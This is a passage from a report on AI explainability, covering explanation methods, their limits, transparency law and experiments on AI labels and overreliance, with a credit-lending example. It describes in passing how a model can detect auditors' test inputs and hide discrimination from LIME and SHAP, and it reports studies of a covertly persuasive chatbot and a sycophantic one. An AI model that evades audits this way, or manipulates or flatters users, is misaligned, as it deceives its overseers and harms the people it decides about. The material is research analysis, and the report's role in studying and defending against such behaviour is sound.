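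- the method had better theory behind it or was newer (33%)
- the explanation matched their intuition (32%)
- LIME and SHAP suit tables of data (23%)

Of the 14 who had encountered the problem in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving it and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The numbers are small, but choosing by intuition is worrying. If a model relies on something it shouldn't, the faithful explanation will be surprising, and an analyst who trusts her intuition will discard it.

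*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defends feature attribution methods by arguing that many of them calculate different quantities, so we should expect them to disagree. A disagreement is informative only if both methods explain the same output, use the same baseline and fill in missing inputs the same way. This defense is useful to a data scientist, who can check those settings, but less so to a borrower, who sees only the result for whichever quantity the lender chose to report.

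*XALIGN* (2026) treats disagreement between explanation methods as a sign of uncertainty. In its credit example, the methods agreed on loan duration and amount but disagreed on the effect of age for most age groups, so an analyst should be more cautious about age. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that explanation methods agree more. That could make a lender's letters more consistent, though two methods can agree and both misrepresent the model.

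### Models built to produce harmless explanations

The lender has been honest so far, but a dishonest one could build a discriminatory model for which LIME and SHAP return innocent-looking reasons, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019). Both methods test the model on artificial variants of an applicant. If the model can tell those variants from real applicants, it can treat the variants fairly and still discriminate against real people.

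An auditor who receives only the explanations would see "debt" and "income" and might conclude that the model ignores race. Even honest staff at the lender could be deceived if an outside company supplied the model.

Collecting more explanations may not help much. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) considers an auditor or group of applicants that pools many decisions and explanations to check for contradictions. If the model uses many inputs, this check may require an impractically large number of cases, because each explanation covers only people very similar to one applicant, so two explanations rarely overlap.

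*XAudit* (Yadav, 2022) reports a more optimistic result for simple linear models, where counterfactual explanations greatly helped an auditor find out whether a model was sensitive to a particular input. However, the auditor in that study chose which cases to ask about, and the explanations were truthful.

Someone who suspects discrimination should ask for access to the model itself. She can run real applications through it, change only the applicant's sex or ethnicity where the model uses it, and compare results between groups. If the records are real, a model can't easily detect that these runs are tests.

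### What an attribution can't reveal about the model

Even without manipulation, contributions can leave a borrower's main question unanswered. Suppose again that she differs from the reference applicant only in owing €15,000 instead of €5,000, and scores 575 instead of 645. Debt then contributes −70 points to her score.

In one possible model, the score falls steadily as debt rises. In another, it falls to 555 at €12,000 and then climbs back to 575 at €15,000. Debt contributes −70 in both, because the contributions must add up to the difference between the applicants' scores. But repaying €1,000 would raise her score in the first model and lower it in the second.

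Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general version of this. Someone who sees only the contributions can't be sure of doing better than random guessing when asked how the model behaves near the applicant, for example whether more debt raises or lowers the score. The result applies under these conditions:

- The contributions add up to the difference from the baseline, and if the inputs act separately, each contribution depends only on its own part of the model. SHAP and integrated gradients both meet this condition.
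- The baseline includes cases that are clearly different from the applicant.
- The model could take many shapes, as a neural network can.
- The person has no other knowledge that rules out some of those shapes.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so the methods may still do better on ordinary models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method performed close to random guessing on images.

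One recommended test is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model many times. With ten inputs, and assuming that the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90% reliability whether a 5% change in an input moves the output by more than 1%. A lender can run a scoring model that many times, but a borrower can't because she has no access to it.

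*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extended the negative results to other methods but also showed when explanations are informative. Here, an explanation is informative if it narrows down how the model might treat other cases, beyond what the decision already revealed. SHAP is informative for shallow decision trees but not for trees of unlimited depth. Counterfactuals are uninformative for smooth models in general but informative if there is a limit on how fast the model's output can change.

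This gives defenders a reasonable answer, because lenders often restrict their models. If the lender also disclosed that more debt never raises a score, the borrower could rule out the model in which repaying €1,000 hurts her. A counterfactual that is "uninformative" in this sense can still be true of the one case it describes.

The findings also support Rudin's case for simple models. Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for everyone only if it is already simple, and they prove one version of this for tables of data.

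### Shapley values for irrelevant inputs

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, object to Shapley values on logical grounds. They look for the smallest groups of inputs that guarantee the model's decision whatever values the other inputs take. An input that belongs to no such group is *irrelevant* to that decision.

Shapley values can assign a contribution to an input that is irrelevant to the decision being explained. For example, suppose a lender refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy or a low income. If half of all applicants have a past bankruptcy and half, independently, have low incomes, the lender refuses 75% of them. An applicant with a past bankruptcy and a high income would be refused whatever her income, so her income is irrelevant. Yet Shapley values divide the difference of 25 percentage points between her certain refusal and the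 average refusal rate into +37.5 for the bankruptcy and −12.5 for her income.

A defender could reply that −12.5 is correct, because a high income does improve an applicant's chances on average. The defender is asking how each input shifts the result from the average, while the critic is asking what guaranteed this refusal. The objection is more serious when an irrelevant input ranks above a relevant one. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) concentrates on these ranking errors because people usually read Shapley values as a ranking. Much of the early evidence came from checking every possible function of a few inputs, which proves that these errors happen but not that they are common in real credit models.

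*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) sets out in detail the proof that Shapley values are unique, but this proof doesn't answer the objection because it assumes that a way to measure the value of a group of inputs has already been chosen. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), a paper from the critics' side, traces the problem to that measure, not to Shapley's formula.

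The critics have since proposed repairs in *The Explanation Game* (2025) and other work. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes corrected scores that are zero if and only if an input is irrelevant. In the example, if a group of inputs is given value only when it guarantees the refusal, the bankruptcy gets the whole score and income gets zero.

### Equally accurate models with different reasons

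Lenders can usually choose from many models that predict about equally well, a situation called *model multiplicity*. Suppose a lender trains one model that relies mainly on total debt and another that relies mainly on how much of their card limits people use. Because these inputs rise and fall together, the models are equally accurate. Both would refuse a woman with large debts and nearly full cards, but her refusal letter would give her debts as the reason under the first model and her card use under the second. Only the first model would refuse a man with a large car loan and unused cards.

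*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no single ranking of correlated inputs, such as debt and card use, can match equally good models that put them in opposite orders. The lender can give each model its own ranking, but the order may then change whenever it retrains. It can also call the two inputs tied, which leaves the ranking incomplete. The proof is four lines long, and a computer has checked it.

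The number of borrowers this affects is harder to estimate. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, removing the fitted model's errors changed the main reason for only about 7% of refused applicants. That share could be larger for models that differ more from each other.

A lender can still explain a decision faithfully despite multiplicity. Although both models would refuse the woman, the lender used only one to decide her application, and the Court of Justice's phrase "actually applied" refers to that one. The lender should therefore keep the exact version it used. But the reason "your card use" depends on that model as well as on her, so she shouldn't take it as proof that her card use makes her a bad risk. With an equally accurate model, the reason might have been different, and another lender might have lent to the man with the car loan.

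A lender could retrain its model several times and mention when the order of the main reasons for refusing an applicant changes. It shouldn't send the applicant an average of the reasons from all those models, because it didn't base the refusal on that average.

### Whether any rule requires a test

US credit law comes close to requiring faithfulness. Under the CFPB's official commentary, the stated reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The commentary does not prescribe a test or a minimum score, and it lets lenders choose among methods that can give different reasons. The CFPB circular that expected lenders to validate post hoc explanations is no longer in force. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* notes that a 2026 rule removed from Regulation B the "effects test", which concerned practices that harm a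 protected group even without intent. The duty to give reasons remained in place.

The EU rules are less explicit. Article 86 of the AI Act requires a "clear and meaningful" explanation, and Article 13 requires that deployers can interpret a system's output, but neither sets a threshold for faithfulness. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) interprets the Act as requiring every explanation to be at least faithful and robust. This interpretation is sensible, since a false explanation is hardly meaningful, however clear it is, but a company could dispute it. The paper also rates LIME and SHAP highly for faithfulness, which is generous given how easily a provider can fool them, and says that a high rating doesn't guarantee compliance.

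Under the GDPR, the Court's requirement to explain what a company "actually applied" implies that the explanation must be faithful to the model, but leaves authorities and courts to decide how to check this. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), researchers showed legal scholars several explanation methods and could not conclude that any complied with the GDPR. The scholars' judgements depended largely on whether an explanation would help people exercise their rights. An unfaithful explanation could appear to pass that test, because a reader can't see that it is wrong.

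The ISO/IEC (2025) technical specification on explainability, TS 6254, has a clause on evaluating the part of a system that produces explanations. But its stated scope is to describe methods and give guidance on their use, and following it is voluntary. The European transparency standard still in preparation could go further by requiring providers to report the test they used, its reference values, and the result.

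## What people understand and do with notices and explanations

An applicant refused a loan may not know what to do with an explanation, even if it matches the lender's model exactly. The transparency rules rely on people acting on what they learn. Notices are meant to help people recognise AI, instructions for use to help deployers judge how far to trust an output, and explanations to help people contest decisions. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, staff who oversee a high-risk system are also expected to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to go along with a machine. Experiments provide much stronger evidence that notices help people recognise AI than that the other measures work as intended.

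### Notices in chats and phone calls

People notice a prominent AI label. In the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults each discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot for *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They instructed the chatbot to persuade participants with facts and evidence and not to reveal this goal. One group saw no notice. A second group saw an AI label before the chat and a banner during it, and 97.8% of this group remembered the label afterwards.

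The label made no practical difference to persuasion. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without it and by 13.1 points with it, and the data rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points either way. People probably learned nothing new from the label, since 98–99% of every group knew they had talked to an AI. Almost 30% of the people who saw no label remembered seeing one.

A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. They also argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. The study used issues on which chatbots were known to persuade people and required at least two rounds of conversation, whereas a real voter could leave at any time. Even so, telling people the chatbot's purpose halved its influence, while telling them only what it was had no effect.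 EU law doesn't generally require a chatbot to disclose its purpose, though the Commission's rule that agents must say for whom they act comes closer.

Warning people about a chatbot's behaviour doesn't always stop it from influencing them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people and a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to flatter its users and agree with them. A basic AI notice had no detectable effect on what people thought of it. Explicit warnings about sycophancy lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and had little effect on whether people followed the chatbot's advice.

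In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and showed the rest no label. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on participants' opinions of the policy, judgements of the message's accuracy or willingness to share it.

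A notice matters more on the phone, where people may mistake a synthetic voice for a human one. In a field experiment published in 2019 as *Machines vs. Humans*, Xueming Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from chatbots or employees. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient employees and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the same chatbot identified itself at the start, purchases fell by more than 79.7%, and customers became curt and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

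The effect can be much smaller. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) studied calls from a Chinese freight platform to 11,000 truck drivers. Disclosing that the caller was a chatbot cut the response rate by about 11%. The effect may be smaller because drivers who need work have a reason to stay on the line whoever is calling, or because people have got used to bots since the earlier experiment. The two experiments can't show which explanation is right.

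Luo and colleagues found that telling customers later in the call that they were talking to a bot reduced the loss of sales. A company in the EU generally can't wait, because the notice is due by the first interaction. Waiting would also defeat the purpose of the notice, since customers would find out only after hearing most of the pitch.

### The cost of being honest

Disclosing AI use can reduce trust, which gives companies and professionals a reason to avoid it. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments in which Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona tested how more than 5,000 people reacted to someone who admitted using AI. Students trusted a professor 16% less if he disclosed using it for grading. Investors' trust in a firm fell by 18% when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in a graphic designer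 fell by 20%. Softer wording, such as saying that a person had reviewed the output, didn't prevent the drop.

Trust fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI. This should encourage honesty, but only if exposure is likely. Suppose a firm loses 18% of its investors' trust if it discloses its use of AI and 30% if a journalist exposes it. Staying silent then loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 60%. A duty to disclose therefore needs inspections or reliable detection behind it, or honest firms will lose more trust than firms that stay silent.

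The University of Arizona notes that this penalty may fade as AI becomes more common. The stated reason for using AI also seems to matter. According to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), people reacted better to AI-generated news images when the publisher said it had used them to protect someone's privacy than when it cited lower costs. They still trusted the publisher less than if it had used photographs.

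### Labels on images and news

Readers treat an AI label as a clue to whether content is true, as well as to how it was made. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested this with 4,976 people in the United States and the UK. People rated headlines as less accurate when they carried the label, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a similar drop in a random sample of UK adults, so the effect isn't limited to the volunteers who usually fill in online surveys.

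*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) shows the side effects most clearly. In its experiment, 1,354 people in the EU and the United States judged 24 social media posts. Half the posts had AI-generated images and half did not, and half of each group made a false claim.

| Post | What happened when the feed contained AI labels |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | People rejected it slightly more often (84.9% with a label, 82.1% without) |
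| True claim, AI image | People believed it less often |
| False claim, human-made image | People believed it more often |
| True claim, human-made image | No significant change |

On the posts that legislators worry about most, the labels led to only about three more correct answers per 100. Overall, people became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The labels made people a little more likely to believe false captions on genuine photographs, which are an old and common form of misinformation.

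Labelling some content may make people believe unlabelled content more. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six of them with AI-generated or AI-altered images. Two of the three groups saw labels on three of these six images. On a scale from 0 to 1, an "AI-generated" label lowered people's belief that the event had happened by about 0.09 (0.27 standard deviations), and a "Misleading" label had almost the same effect. Belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much.

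That increase is small for one image, but most images in a real feed have no label. If people see ten unlabelled images for every labelled one, the increases add up to 0.19, about twice the decrease for the labelled image. This assumes that the effect is as strong when labels are rarer, which the experiment did not test. The increase may be partly justified, because it was clearest for genuine photographs (0.024) and was not significant for unlabelled AI images (0.011).

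Results from other experiments on this effect are mixed. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people in which partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. In *It Works When It Works*, labels made unlabelled AI images seem human-made but also made people more suspicious of everything, and these reactions cancelled out to a total effect close to zero. The effect is probably small and dependent on the setting. It still matters in the EU, where private individuals don't have to label their deepfakes.

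The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of experiments on AI-generated misinformation, covering 60 effects and 33,801 participants. Labels modestly lowered credibility on average, but results varied widely. Correcting a claim before people encountered it worked more consistently, but this requires knowing the claim in advance.

### How people behave when they know AI will assess them

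A notice can change the data that a system uses. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with more than 13,000 participants. Those who expected an AI to assess them presented themselves as more analytical and played down their intuition and emotions, because they assumed that an AI gives analysis more weight. An employer that announces its hiring software may therefore get applications shaped by applicants' guesses about the software.

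Explaining how an AI will assess people can reduce their guesswork about it. The University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?* describes job interviewees who exaggerated for an AI evaluator. The AI scored them the same as equally qualified honest candidates, while human evaluators generally marked them down. Interviewees exaggerated less once they learned how the AI would evaluate them.

A practical argument for California's detailed pre-use notice over the bare notice in Article 26(11) of the AI Act is that describing the criteria gives applicants less reason to guess them. Applicants who are told only "We will use AI to assess your interview" may try to work out which answers the AI favors. However, a description of the criteria could also help a dishonest applicant decide what to exaggerate.

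### Whether a clear model helps people catch its mistakes

Seeing how a scoring model works might help a credit officer spot its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in four experiments. They recruited 3,800 people online to estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Some people saw a formula with two inputs, some saw one with eight, and some saw only the predicted price. The formulas gave the same predictions for almost all the apartments, so any difference between the groups came from what they could see.

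People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what it would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-input version, even though following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

An invented apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its predicted price was far too high. Surprisingly, participants who could see the formula corrected this price less than those who couldn't, even though the cause of the mistake was on their screens. A second experiment with lower prices had the same result.

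This probably happened because people were too busy with the numbers to notice the odd apartment. When the researchers added a message pointing out unusual apartments, the difference almost disappeared. In another experiment, participants first wrote down their own estimates, and those who later saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than participants in the earlier experiments did.

These findings don't refute Rudin's case for readable models, because an auditor with a week to study a scorecard can find a bad rule that someone who looks at it for half a minute per case may miss. The participants also weren't property experts. But a bank shouldn't assume that its credit officers will catch errors just because they can see the scorecard. It could have them record their own view before they see the score, and it could mark unusual applications on the screen.

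### Explanations that raise acceptance of good and bad advice

Early studies often found that people decided better when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI in these studies was usually far more accurate than the people. Anything that persuaded people to agree with the AI, even a bad explanation, would therefore have improved their results.

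One study used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. More than 1,600 people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw an explanation highlighting the most influential words reached 88%, which was not a significant difference.

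The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI is right about 42 of 50 reviews, and that explanations make people accept right advice 2 percentage points more often and wrong advice 10 points more often. People would then gain 0.84 correct answers on the 42 reviews and lose 0.80 on the other 8. A bank whose explanations had these effects would see almost no change in its overall accuracy, but it would make more wrong decisions about the applicants its model had misjudged.

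The book reviews were an exception. Explanations improved accuracy there by about 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were easy to see.

Language models explain their answers in fluent prose, which can be even more persuasive. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

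Explanations help when they make an answer easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 731 people mazes to solve with an AI's advice. Explanations led people to accept fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking the answer much less work than solving the maze. A recruiter can check "manages a team of eight (CV, page 2)" in seconds. A credit officer who reads "existing debt −34" can check the debt but not the 34, so the number mostly gives her a reason to agree.

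### Finding an error or winning an appeal

To contest a decision, a refused applicant has to understand it, find something wrong with it or know what to change, and then persuade the organisation. Researchers have mostly tested whether people understand the decision.

Greta Warren, Mark Keane and Ruth Byrne compared types of explanation in *Features of Explainability* (2022). In their study, 127 participants saw a simple system judge whether people had drunk too much to drive, then predicted its decisions in new cases. Counterfactual explanations ("if he had drunk less, he would have been under the limit") led to more accurate predictions than no explanation, but no more accurate than explanations that named a cause. Participants still found the counterfactuals more satisfying and trusted them more. A lender that chose its refusal letter based on which version customers liked could therefore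 pick one that is no more helpful to them.

People may understand a system better when they can experiment with it. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues tested explanations of a university admissions algorithm on 199 people. Those who could change an applicant's details and watch the result understood the algorithm better than those who saw a fixed explanation, but they needed more time and didn't trust the algorithm more.

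None of these people had been refused anything. The best evidence on finding real errors concerns credit reports. For its *Report to Congress* (2012), the US Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 consumers review their own reports with an expert's help. About one in four found an error that might affect their credit score. Four in five of those who filed a dispute got some change to their report, but only about one in 20 of all participants saw their score change by more than 25 points.

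These consumers had their complete data and someone to help them read it, and a standard US refusal letter provides neither. If the lender has the wrong date for an applicant's move, she can spot the error from "six months at your current address" but not from "length of residence". Showing people which of their data a company used, as the Court of Justice requires, is therefore probably more useful for finding errors than a ranking of inputs.

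Most people with a reason to appeal don't appeal. In 2023, private insurers in the US Medicare Advantage programme refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance, according to 2025 figures from the health policy organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.7% of these refusals, although the insurers had to give specific reasons in writing. The insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed decisions. The people who appealed probably had stronger cases, so the others would have won less often, but many of them must have had a good chance.

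These refusals didn't necessarily involve AI, and KFF's figures don't show whether better reasons would have led to more appeals. A lender could test this by randomly assigning refused applicants to receive a standard letter, a list of how much each factor contributed to the decision, or a counterfactual, then counting how many in each group found an error or got the decision changed.

### Whether transparency leaves too much to individuals

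Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) of a "transparency fallacy". Most people lack the time, money and expertise to use individual rights against an algorithm, so a right to an explanation can look like protection without protecting them. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in *Seeing without Knowing* (2016) that seeing how a system works doesn't give people the power to change it. A company can also use disclosure as an excuse, by saying that the customer knew she was talking to a bot or that the applicant could have appealed.

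The experiments give this objection considerable support. Participants read and remembered the chatbot label, but it didn't make them harder to persuade. People who catch a model's errors tend to have expert help, time or a warning about the specific case, but a job applicant with 30 other applications to send has none of these.

Defenders of transparency reply that most of the benefit comes from a few specialists who read the information most people ignore. In 2018, the German campaign OpenSCHUFA asked people to request their credit data from SCHUFA and donate the results. Journalists at *Der Spiegel* and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed more than 2,000 of these reports and found people with poor scores despite having no negative entries. Someone who saw only their own report would not have known that others had the same problem. In Rotterdam, Lighthouse Reports used freedom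 of information requests to obtain a model the city had used to select welfare recipients for fraud investigations. Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* reported in 2023 that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch raised a person's risk score.

This reply is convincing where outsiders can get the information, as with public registers, published audits and documents that a regulator can demand. But a refusal letter reaches one person, and only a union, a consumer group or a campaign can collect enough letters to use as evidence. Privacy groups and drivers' organisations have done this in Europe, but someone has to pay for the work. The findings can also come too late for people a model has already selected, as in Rotterdam, where the investigation appeared after the city had stopped using the model.

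The objection is therefore strongest against rules that rely only on the affected person, such as the New York City duty that officials enforced mainly by waiting for complaints. It is weaker where a regulator checks the notices and can punish the company without a complaint. People seem to want this kind of enforcement. The participants whom Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told about the chatbot's hidden instructions were more resistant to its arguments and also supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it.

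## Choosing an explanation method for each system, and where methods fall short of the rules

A list of 40 input weights may help a developer find a bug, but a refused borrower needs to know which of her data to check. An organisation therefore has to choose an explanation method for each system, and often for each reader. It can do this by answering six questions in order:

1. Who needs the explanation, and what will they do with it?
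2. Which rule applies, and what does it require?
3. What access does the organisation have to the model?
4. Would an inherently interpretable model do the job?
5. Which method answers the reader's question with the access available?
6. How will the organisation test the explanation?

Teams that start with question 5 because free SHAP software is easy to find may reach the earlier questions too late to act on the answers. For example, a bank that has already signed a five-year contract for a scoring service may be unable to switch to an interpretable model or get the access that a good method needs.

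### Three guides to the choice

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wrote the most practical of the three guides with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The ICO's *Explaining decisions made with artificial intelligence* (2022) helps most with the first and fourth questions. One of its chapters, the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, distinguishes six types of explanation:

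- **Rationale:** why the organisation reached the decision
- **Responsibility:** who develops and manages the system, and who can review the decision
- **Data:** which data went into the decision, and how
- **Fairness:** what the organisation did to prevent bias, and whether it treated this person equitably
- **Safety and performance:** how accurate and reliable the system is
- **Impact:** how the organisation considered the effects on the person and on society

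Methods such as SHAP mainly help explain the rationale for a decision. The ICO's *Task 1*, the chapter on choosing between types of explanation, recommends rationale and responsibility explanations in most cases, and the other types depending on the sector and the stakes. Software that sorts complaints for a luxury goods shop needs far less explaining than software that prioritises patients in critical care. The organisation can put the most relevant types of explanation in the letter and link to the rest.

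Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, help more with testing. They wrote for NIST, the US standards institute, and proposed four principles:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons.
- **Meaningful:** the intended reader understands them.
- **Explanation accuracy:** they correctly reflect how the system produced its output.
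- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough.

For example, software that identifies birds should report that it found no bird in a picture of an apple, instead of naming the most likely species. The second and third principles can conflict. "Tornado warning: take action" is easy to understand but doesn't explain why forecasters issued it.

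The international specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 is closer to a catalogue. It lists the objectives of different readers, from developers and auditors to "AI subjects", and sorts methods by properties such as depth, completeness, form (numbers, pictures, text or examples) and the access they need. The draft of March 2025, ISO/IEC (2025), separates two meanings of "black box". Outsiders can obtain only the outputs of a *closed box*, while the model in an *opaque box* isn't readable even to someone who has it. A language model with downloadable weights is opaque but not closed. A scorecard rented over the internet is only closed, so the supplier could open it by handing over a page of points.

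The guides differ on whether an explanation must reflect how the system actually reached its decision. NIST's third principle requires this. The ICO's *Task 3* calls for explanation tools that approximate the model closely, and for organisations to tell staff and affected people that the tools don't give the full picture. The ISO/IEC draft also accepts a "justification", meaning information sufficient to reach the decision, whether or not it affected the system. Under the draft, a bank could explain a refusal by citing an applicant's debts even if the model had refused her because of her postcode. That explanation would fail NIST's third principle.

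The sources also differ on interpretable models. The ICO advises organisations to prefer them and avoid black boxes when the data describe people's behaviour or social characteristics. It says more complex models may suit biological or physical data, such as scans. Phillips and colleagues only report the dispute over whether interpretable models are less accurate, and ISO/IEC lists interpretable components as one of four technical approaches.

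All three guides are voluntary. The ICO's *Part 3* states that the British guidance is under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act. Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) reports that the regulator is preparing a formal code of practice on AI and automated decisions, so British organisations may soon have firmer instructions.

### Five systems

The table applies the questions to five systems in the EU.

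| System | Reader and purpose | Method | Notice owed | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scorecard | Applicant, to check her data and contest a refusal | Points lost against a named comparison applicant | The refusal and the automated processing, under the credit directive | Why the lender set the cut-off where it did |
| Boosted-tree hiring filter | Rejected applicant, to correct an error or contest the result | Shapley values for groups of inputs, plus a counterfactual | GDPR notice if the filter alone rejects people; AI Act notice from December 2027 | How the inputs combined, and whether the filter disadvantages people like her |
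| Chest X-ray reader | Radiologist, to decide whether to overrule a flag | Local test results and a confidence figure, with a heatmap as a pointer | None to the patient under the AI Act's rules on decisions | Which feature in the highlighted area mattered |
| Language model drafting benefit decisions | Claimant, to appeal; caseworker, to check the draft | Legal grounds with cited evidence, a log and reruns | AI Act notice from December 2027, if the system is high-risk | Influences that the draft doesn't mention |
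| Recommender feed | User, to change the feed; regulator, to assess risks | Main signals and their weights | Main parameters in the terms and conditions, under the Digital Services Act | Why the model expected this user to react to this post |

**The scorecard** is already interpretable, so the lender mainly has to choose the comparison applicant. But the ICO found that some banks and insurers also train an opaque "challenger" model on the same data, to compare with the scorecard or improve it. If credit officers see the challenger's results when they decide, the ICO expects the bank to explain both models to the same standard. A letter that lists only scorecard points would then leave out part of the decision.

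Before using SHAP to explain the **hiring filter**, the employer needs to compare its boosted trees with a model that recruiters can read. Suppose the trees have an AUC of 0.81 and an additive model trained on the same applications has 0.80. A gain of 0.01 seems a poor reason to give up the readable model. If the employer keeps the trees, it should also explain their fairness. The ICO gives the example of a model that learns to prefer applicants from all-male schools because past executives went there. One applicant's Shapley values can't show whether the filter disadvantages women as a group in this way, so the employer has to compare results between groups and publish them alongside the individual reasons.

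NIST's principle of knowledge limits matters most for **the X-ray reader**. If the manufacturer tested the software only on adults, the software should not score a child's X-ray. For an adult, the screen could read: "Possible collapsed lung. In this hospital's test, 88 of 100 flags at this confidence level were correct. We have not tested patients with chest drains." A radiologist who sees a drain can act on the last sentence at once.

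**The benefits office** can avoid much of the difficulty by having the caseworker decide first. She records the legal ground, and the model turns it into a letter: "We refused your claim because your household income in March was €1,520 and the limit is €1,450." The claimant can check both figures. The letter also needs no visible AI label, because it isn't published to inform the public.

The office's task is harder when the model recommends the outcome, for example by judging whether a claimant had a good reason to miss an appointment. The caseworker should then write down her own view before reading the draft, and the office should rerun the model with any disputed fact corrected.

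The two designs may also fall into different legal categories. Improving a document's style, for example, can fall outside the high-risk category unless the system profiles people, according to *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual for companies by Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center, commissioned by Austria's social affairs ministry.

### Explaining a recommender feed

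BEUC counts the Digital Services Act among the EU laws that contain a form of the right to explanation. For feeds, the explanation is mostly global. Article 27 requires online platforms, except small ones, to set out in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems, the reasons for those parameters' relative importance, and how users can change them. Under Article 38, the largest platforms must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Article 17 entitles users to a specific statement of reasons when a platform demotes their post for breaking its rules, but users have no equally clear right to know why they were shown a particular post.

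In 2023 Twitter published part of its ranking code and the weights, which showed how informative a global explanation can be. The system predicted how likely a user was to react to a post in various ways, multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5 and a report to moderators −369. A 10% chance of a like added 0.05 points, and a 1% chance of a reply added 0.135. A 0.1% chance of a report subtracted 0.369, more than the other two combined.

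Anyone could see from these weights that the system rewarded posts that start conversations, including arguments. But a neural network calculated the probabilities, so the weights don't explain why it predicted that a particular user would reply to a particular post.

Explanations of individual items are mainly available for advertisements, and they can mislead. Athanasios Andreou and colleagues tested Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" feature in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018). When an advertiser had chosen several characteristics, the explanation showed at most one, apparently the most common. An advertiser who targeted people by a sensitive interest could therefore hide that interest by adding a very common characteristic.

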